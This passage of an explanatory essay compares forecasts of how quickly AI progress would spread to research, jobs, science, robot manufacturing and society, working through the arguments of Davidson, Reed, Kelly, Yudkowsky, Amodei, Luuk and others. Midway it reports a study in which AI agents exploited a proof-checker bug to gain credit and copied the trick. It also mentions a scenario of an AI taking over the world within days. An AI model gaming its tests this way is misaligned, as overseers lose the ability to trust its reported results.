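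They raise a deeper objection, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn from ideas people have already put into words, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They think it very unlikely that a modern language model could work out general relativity if it were trained on the same amount of text, but the text contained only the science known before Newton.

If this is right, AI would have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them against the physical world, which might limit AI progress to the pace of experimental science. This would restore much of the original sceptical argument.

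The example is less convincing for software, because researchers can experiment on neural networks in a data centre, whereas understanding gravity requires observing the physical world. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine does not always need human concepts to make discoveries, although every game of Go has a clear winner and AI research has no such clear measure of success.

An AI that tries to improve itself needs a test of whether it has succeeded, and people may struggle to write good tests for systems more capable than themselves. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof-checking program that let it rewrite a hard problem as a trivial one and still get credit. Many other agents copied the trick, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers.

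So feedback can be unreliable even in mathematics. The agents received feedback quickly, but it was wrong, and more practice would only have made them better at cheating. Developers can fix a bug like this once they find it, but if each new one takes longer to find, testing could become the growing delay in the table above.

### An experiment that could narrow the dispute

The dispute is over the first premise, that expertise requires interaction with the world. This is not true in general, because machines have become expert at Go and at parts of mathematics without physical experience. For AI research, the question is whether a system can learn to use unfamiliar techniques well from the evidence available in a data centre. Davidson thinks it can, after some delay, while Reed thinks much of the necessary experience is missing.

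Developers could directly test how quickly a model learns a new training technique. They could keep the technique out of the model's training data, give the model one paper about it, and measure how many examples, how much computing and how many days the model needs to use it as well as a familiar one. They could repeat the test with later models and with techniques less and less like the Transformer.

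If learning came to require less effort, the paradigm tax would be temporary, as Davidson expects. If the effort stayed in proportion to the rest of the work, the equal slowdown in his argument would be about right. If it kept rising, each stage of the explosion could take longer than the last, even though none of the research required a physical laboratory.

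## How far the physical world would delay the wider effects

If AI became far better than people at AI research using only the experience available in a data centre, it would still not have learned how to run a hospital ward, develop a drug or build a factory. How soon it could do these things depends on how much of the work it could learn from recordings and simulations, and on how long the rest would take to learn in the real world.

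### Three hundred years of work in four months

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson expects a software intelligence explosion to produce learning methods that are about as sample-efficient as people, or more so. AI would then be able to learn most jobs but would have no data about them. He suggests that 1,000 people in each job could supply the data by recording their screens and wearing cameras on their heads. Within four months, AI would have 300 years of experience in each job.

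The arithmetic is right, since a thousand people working for a third of a year put in about 333 working years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 667,000 hours, or about eight 40-year careers. Covering a thousand occupations with a thousand people each would take a million people, which would be a big project but would employ only a tiny share of the world's workforce.

But no recording is longer than four months, which matters in any job where results arrive late. If a decision takes a month to show its effect, the recordings capture both the decision and the result in about 75% of cases. With a delay of three months the share falls to 25%, and beyond four months it is zero. A manager who hires someone in March may not know until the following year whether it was a good choice. Recording more people would not help, because their recordings would also stop within four months.

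Old files could fill part of this gap. A company has records of whom it hired five years ago and how they turned out, so AI could connect past decisions with present results. But the files usually leave out what the manager noticed in the interview, which may be the part worth learning.

The recordings would also miss rare and seasonal events. If an emergency happens once in 1,000 working years, the chance that anyone records it is only about 28%. Recording an American tax accountant for four months over the summer would miss the spring filing season.

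Finally, recordings only show what other people tried. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) mentions that some basic results in computer science suggest that a learner that can ask its own questions learns at a very different rate from one that only sees the answers to other people's questions. AI trained on the recordings would therefore need some practice of its own, which could take years in jobs where results arrive late.

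Late results are less of a problem if AI only has to match people. Human managers also see the results of few of their decisions before others consider them competent, and an AI that imitated good managers might do as well. Late results would mainly delay AI becoming much better than people at such jobs.

Davidson is more worried that companies will refuse to share their data. A firm's knowledge of its own work is often its main advantage over competitors, and AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. He thinks an AI company could offer a firm more than its expected future profits for the data, or train a version of the AI that only that firm may use. Exclusive versions would slow learning because nobody would pool the data from different firms. Some jobs are also done by only one person, and AI would have to learn them by following that person,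 as an apprentice would.

He guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. He argues that once one company in an industry has adopted AI, the others can't hold out for long. This reasoning is weaker for schools, courts and public hospitals, which rarely lose customers to a faster rival.

### Learning methods and trained networks

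Davidson argues that a learning method developed on digital tasks may work on messy real ones, even if a network trained on the digital tasks does badly at them. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. Developers created the Transformer for text, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. Similarly, the human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savannah, but it also lets people do string theory.

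Developers could also check whether a method transfers by developing it on programming and mathematics, then testing it on a computer game, accounting software and a badly designed government website. A method that coped with all of these would probably cope with many real jobs, and the test could include a few of those too.

The examples show that learning methods can transfer widely, but they show less about how much experience a method needs after the transfer. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 system and its robot hand with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the hand still needed about 13,000 years of simulated experience and failed most of its full scrambles. Chess and Go are also unusually similar, since both have exact rules and a clear winner. Davidson's forecast depends on a method that is both general and sample-efficient, and he is unsure whether training a network from scratch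 will ever be as efficient as human learning. He thinks AI could instead learn on the job from what it keeps in its working context, or from artificial examples based on a little real data.

Reed (2026) takes the opposite view in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that AI becomes good at what it gets to practise, and that AI companies lack the data for it to practise most things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In his view, AI that improved itself in an isolated data centre would keep getting better scores on its own tests without becoming much better at anything else.

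Reed argues that for most tasks, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task step by step. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He notes that the chatbot Claude writes convincingly about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

He also gives two reasons why simulation would not fill the gap:

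- AI can't check a simulation of a task it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test.
- Some information does not exist until people act. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a new product, because the customers themselves don't know yet. Reed credits this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek.

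The second reason seems stronger, but it doesn't always imply a long wait. An online shop can try many designs on real customers in a day, while a company that sells aircraft may wait years for an order. Reed's argument therefore implies that AI is most limited where customers, voters or opponents respond slowly, and where each attempt is expensive.

He illustrates the problem with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is useless within minutes of meeting real opponents. This is a good example of planning without practice, but it is little evidence of how much practice a learner needs, because he rarely plays. 333 working years would be enough for about 55,000 games, and someone who had studied recordings of that many would presumably plan better.

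Reed and Davidson both think AI would need data from real work before it could do most jobs. Davidson expects people to collect most of it within months by recording workers who already know how to do the job, while Reed expects AI to need long and costly practice in the jobs themselves. Reed calls his claim about missing data partly a guess, and Davidson's forecast of a year is also a guess. Nobody has recorded 1,000 people in an ordinary job and measured how well a very sample-efficient learner then does that job.

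### Thinking without experiments

The problem is harder in science, because scientists often want to know something that no one has ever learned. *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium by Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of Wired, argues against the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. Kelly was responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out within hours how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories and has advanced nanotechnology in a few days.

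Kelly replies that no AI could discover how cells age just by reading the literature, because the literature does not contain the answer. Someone has to do experiments, and those have to wait for the cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell quickly, but researchers must then compare the simulation with real cells, which live at their usual pace.

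Yet Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly. He disputes the claim that results would come instantly, but his essay doesn't estimate how much faster science could go.

*Think Twice*, a reply from 2013, suggests that AI could run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, or choose better ones. A more intelligent scientist might learn from ten experiments what others learn from a thousand. People have sometimes had everything they needed for an invention except the idea. The ancient Romans could have built a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783.

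Running ten experiments instead of a thousand would save a lot of money, but it would save time only if some of the thousand had to be run after others.

### A civilisation in a locked box

Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that an intelligence explosion is likely, considers the objection that fast thought is useless without fast instruments and hands. He grants that it applies to some fields, such as astronomy, where researchers who thought twice as fast would still wait just as long for telescopes. Mathematics is at the other extreme, limited almost entirely by thought.

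For the many fields in between, his test is whether equipment stands unused. If it does, the researchers must be the bottleneck. Observatories and particle accelerators schedule every minute of their equipment's time, but most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep.

This is a good argument for some speed-up, but for less than it may suggest. A laboratory that goes from 40 hours a week to all 168 runs 4.2 times as long. The gain could be larger if its equipment also sits idle during the day while people think. But some work, such as growing cells, already continues overnight, which would make the gain smaller.

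Yudkowsky also argues that fast thinkers would learn more from each result. He asks readers to imagine a whole civilisation in a locked box with a slow internet connection, working out everything that each new piece of data implies and looking for the quickest way to obtain better tools. The waiting would seem endless to those inside. In a footnote he jokes about an AI that takes over the world in four days but complains of waiting 20,000 subjective years for its custom-made proteins.

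In his protein example, Yudkowsky mentions laboratories that deliver custom molecules within 72 hours. If an AI needed ten orders, each based on the last, the deliveries would take 30 days at 72 hours each, however many subjective years it spent thinking between them. That would still be a very short time for developing a major new technology, but 500 orders would take about four years. Yudkowsky's view that the waiting "may not seem very large from outside" therefore depends on the AI needing only a small number of rounds.

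Part of his scenario has since come true. He thought that if protein structures could be predicted by reasoning alone, molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many structures with almost the accuracy of laboratory measurements, but nobody has yet built the kind of nanotechnology he had in mind. This does not refute him, because AlphaFold is not a superintelligence that could take the next steps by itself, but the step from prediction to construction was clearly not small. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over roughly 50 years. Its success therefore supports both his claim that a machine can find more in old data than people do and Kelly's claim that somebody has to collect the data first.

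Yudkowsky also acknowledges that human science seems to gain much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. One explanation is that discoveries build on each other, in which case millions of AI copies would help much less than their number suggests. He finds it more plausible that human institutions waste most of the extra talent, a problem that copies of one AI might avoid, but he admits that the sociology of science is not his field.

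### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024, asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are also in short supply. He names five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and so does much else that an experiment depends on.
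- Some data are missing, and intelligence can't replace them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict very far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the need for consent.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, can't be changed at all.

He expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, AI would get around many of them, for example by designing a quicker experiment or a better instrument, though it could never get around physical law. In biology, he thinks AI could make discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He imagines AI directing the whole research process, including the laboratory work, and not just analysing data.

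New treatments could arrive at ten times the current rate even if medical trials stayed slow, because researchers could test ten times as many at once, provided there were enough patients and clinics. Each treatment would still take years. If one takes 12 years to develop and trials take 6 of them, instant thinking would only halve the time.

The delay would then come at the beginning. Suppose AI starts sending ten times as many treatments into six-year trials today. For six years, patients receive new treatments at the old rate. In the following four years they receive 40 years' worth, so the decade brings 46 years of progress. With two-year trials, it would bring 82. These totals assume that the treatments don't build on one another. If they do, running more trials at once would help far less.

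### A model of intelligence with a fixed test time

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put numbers on this argument. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, simulated an agent that makes progress by testing hypotheses. The simulation works like this:

1. The agent faces 100 hypotheses that might improve its position, often mixed with others that never help. It can test some of them only after it has confirmed earlier ones.
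2. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the agent picks the most useful hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random.
3. It tests the hypothesis. A test takes 1 unit of time in a digital field and 100 in a physical one, however intelligent the agent is.
4. If the hypothesis helps, the agent keeps the improvement and may gain access to new hypotheses. It then chooses again, until no further gains are within reach.

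If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would help, the chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β) × r

An agent with β = 0.9 therefore finds the next useful hypothesis faster than one with β = 0.1 by a factor of

(0.9 + 0.1r) / (0.1 + 0.9r)

If half the hypotheses are useful, the factor is only 1.7, because even a poor guesser does well. If 1% are useful, the factor is 8.3. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the factor approaches its upper limit of 9, the ratio of the two values of β.

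In two of the six scenarios Luuk ran, ten important hypotheses also needed outside approval, which made each hypothesis take 20 times as long to test in the digital field and 5 times as long in the physical one.

| Scenario | Hypotheses that never help | Known at the start | Time with β = 0.1 | Time with β = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available | none added | 70% | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
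| Most knowledge available, many false leads | 75% | 70% | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital field | 90% | 10% | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital field with approvals | 90% | 10% | 146 | 52 | 2.8 |
| Physical field | 90% | 10% | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical field with approvals | 90% | 10% | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Intelligence speeds up progress most in the physical field without approvals, but progress there is still slow. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital field. Luuk concludes that a large gain from intelligence need not mean rapid progress. He accepts that digital fields are an exception, because trial and error there can be productive and fast. Approvals slowed the more intelligent agent more, because it lost little time to anything else. In the digital field, they made that agent about 5 times as slow, but the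 less intelligent agent only 1.6 times as slow.

The difference between the digital and physical fields follows almost directly from the assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. The 902 units amount to only about nine tests in a row. These would take about a week at 20 hours each, as in the protein experiments at Ginkgo, but 45 years at five years each. By Luuk's definition, a development is fast if it takes no more than a couple of weeks, so some physical research could be fast. A real problem might need far more than nine tests, since that number comes from the simulation's settings.

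The ceiling of 9 also depends on the chosen values of β. Against an agent with β = 0.009, the ceiling is 100, and the measured speed-up in the physical field was 55. Nobody knows which values of β would describe a human scientist and a superintelligent one. The agent tests one hypothesis at a time, so the model leaves out the time that parallel experiments can save.

Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption. Scientists can invent faster tests, and a more intelligent scientist would presumably invent more of them. He replies that a new method also has to be tested at the old speed. That is true, but that testing may only have to be done once. Suppose an agent spends two tests of 100 units each on a method that makes later tests ten times as fast. The nine tests then take 90 units, for a total of 290 instead of 900.

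In the model, better choices reduce the number of wasted tests, so an agent that already wastes almost none gains very little from choosing even better. Raising β from 0.9 to a perfect 1 made the agent at most 12% faster. Any larger gain would have to come from shorter tests, more tests at once, or problems that need fewer steps.

### Robots that build robots

New technology has little effect until somebody manufactures it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing hundreds of times as fast as the total done by people, so total research effort would grow enormously once AI can do research as well as people. At ten times the historical pace, the three years from the start of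 the Manhattan Project to the first atomic bombs would shrink to less than four months.

They recognise that experiments and construction would hold back some fields, but think research effort would grow enough to allow for that. Their argument has the same weakness as Amodei's estimate, because a century of technology includes long chains in which one machine made the next one possible.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) looks at how fast machines could multiply and describes three stages. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do through cameras and earpieces, and better planning and more workers raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. In the third, much later, tiny machines might build things far faster than large ones can.

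The research note estimates in two ways how long robots would need to double their number:

- US manufacturers produce about half the value of their factories and machines each year, so the equipment could reproduce its own value in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.
- A robot that works day and night at the pace of a very productive worker would do about $240,000 worth of labour a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. New factories take longer to build, which raises the estimate to about a year.

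The main text gives a final estimate of about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". Both estimates assume that robots can already do every physical job as well as people can. Developers would first have to close the gap in robot data, and people would limit the pace until then. The authors call the note rough and say they are less confident in its conclusions.

The doubling time could also shrink as robots become cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after one to five doublings. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when the note appeared, so reaching a billion would take about 13 doublings. The table shows how long these would take, counting from when robots can do all the work.

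| Doublings before growth becomes twice as fast | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth never speeds up | 13 years | 40 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 25 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 17 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years |

The difference between "about a year" and "a few years" matters a great deal. According to the note, existing car factories could switch to making robots, which would give the process a head start. A shortage of a single part, mineral or power supply could delay it. The robots would also need somewhere to work, so people would have to permit a huge amount of construction.

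### How fast people would let it happen

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and people changing their habits as they adopt those products. Each step has its own speed limit, and Waymo's slow start is one of their examples.

Their main historical example is electricity. Factories could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came about 40 years later. Owners first had to rebuild their factories around many small motors instead of one large steam engine, and retrain their workers and managers.

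AI could spread faster than motors did, because software is easier to distribute and a superhuman AI could plan the new factory and train the staff itself. But an owner may still not want to tear down a profitable factory, and a patient may not want a treatment whose long-term effects nobody has studied. More intelligence would help AI persuade some of these people, but it would not give AI the right to decide for them.

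### Different meanings of "rapid"

The forecasts in this section measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

| Forecast by | What would change | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI able to do most work in competitive industries | Within a year of a software explosion |
| Kelly | Scientific discovery | Faster than now, but never instant |
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 |
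| Luuk | New physical technology | Months to years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology in general | A century of progress in a decade |
| Forethought | Number of robots | Doubling in one to a few years at first |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economy and society | Decades |

Kelly and Amodei could both be right, because even if medicine advanced by a century in a decade, its discoveries would not be instant. Luuk would call that decade slow compared with a takeover in hours or weeks, while MacAskill and Moorhouse would call it an explosion compared with the twentieth century. They could all accept each other's descriptions without changing their predictions.

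Davidson also differs from Narayanan and Kapoor partly over whether to count what AI can do or how widely it is used. AI might be able to do most office work within a year, and many offices might still not use it twenty years later. But they also disagree about how companies behave. Davidson thinks competition would force companies to adopt AI quickly, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that reorganising work takes a long time even when the technology is good. The first industries in which AI can do nearly all the work should provide evidence on this.

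The dispute between Davidson and Reed is also factual. If AI can learn a job mainly from recordings, it could become capable long before most companies use it. If it has to learn by doing the job, slow adoption would also slow its learning, because it would get less practice.

The least certain number is how many experiments must be done in sequence before a new technology works. Yudkowsky's locked-box scenario is plausible if it takes ten rounds of three days each, and Kelly's scepticism is plausible if the problem is human ageing and each round takes years. Neither estimated the number, and it probably varies too much between fields for a single answer.
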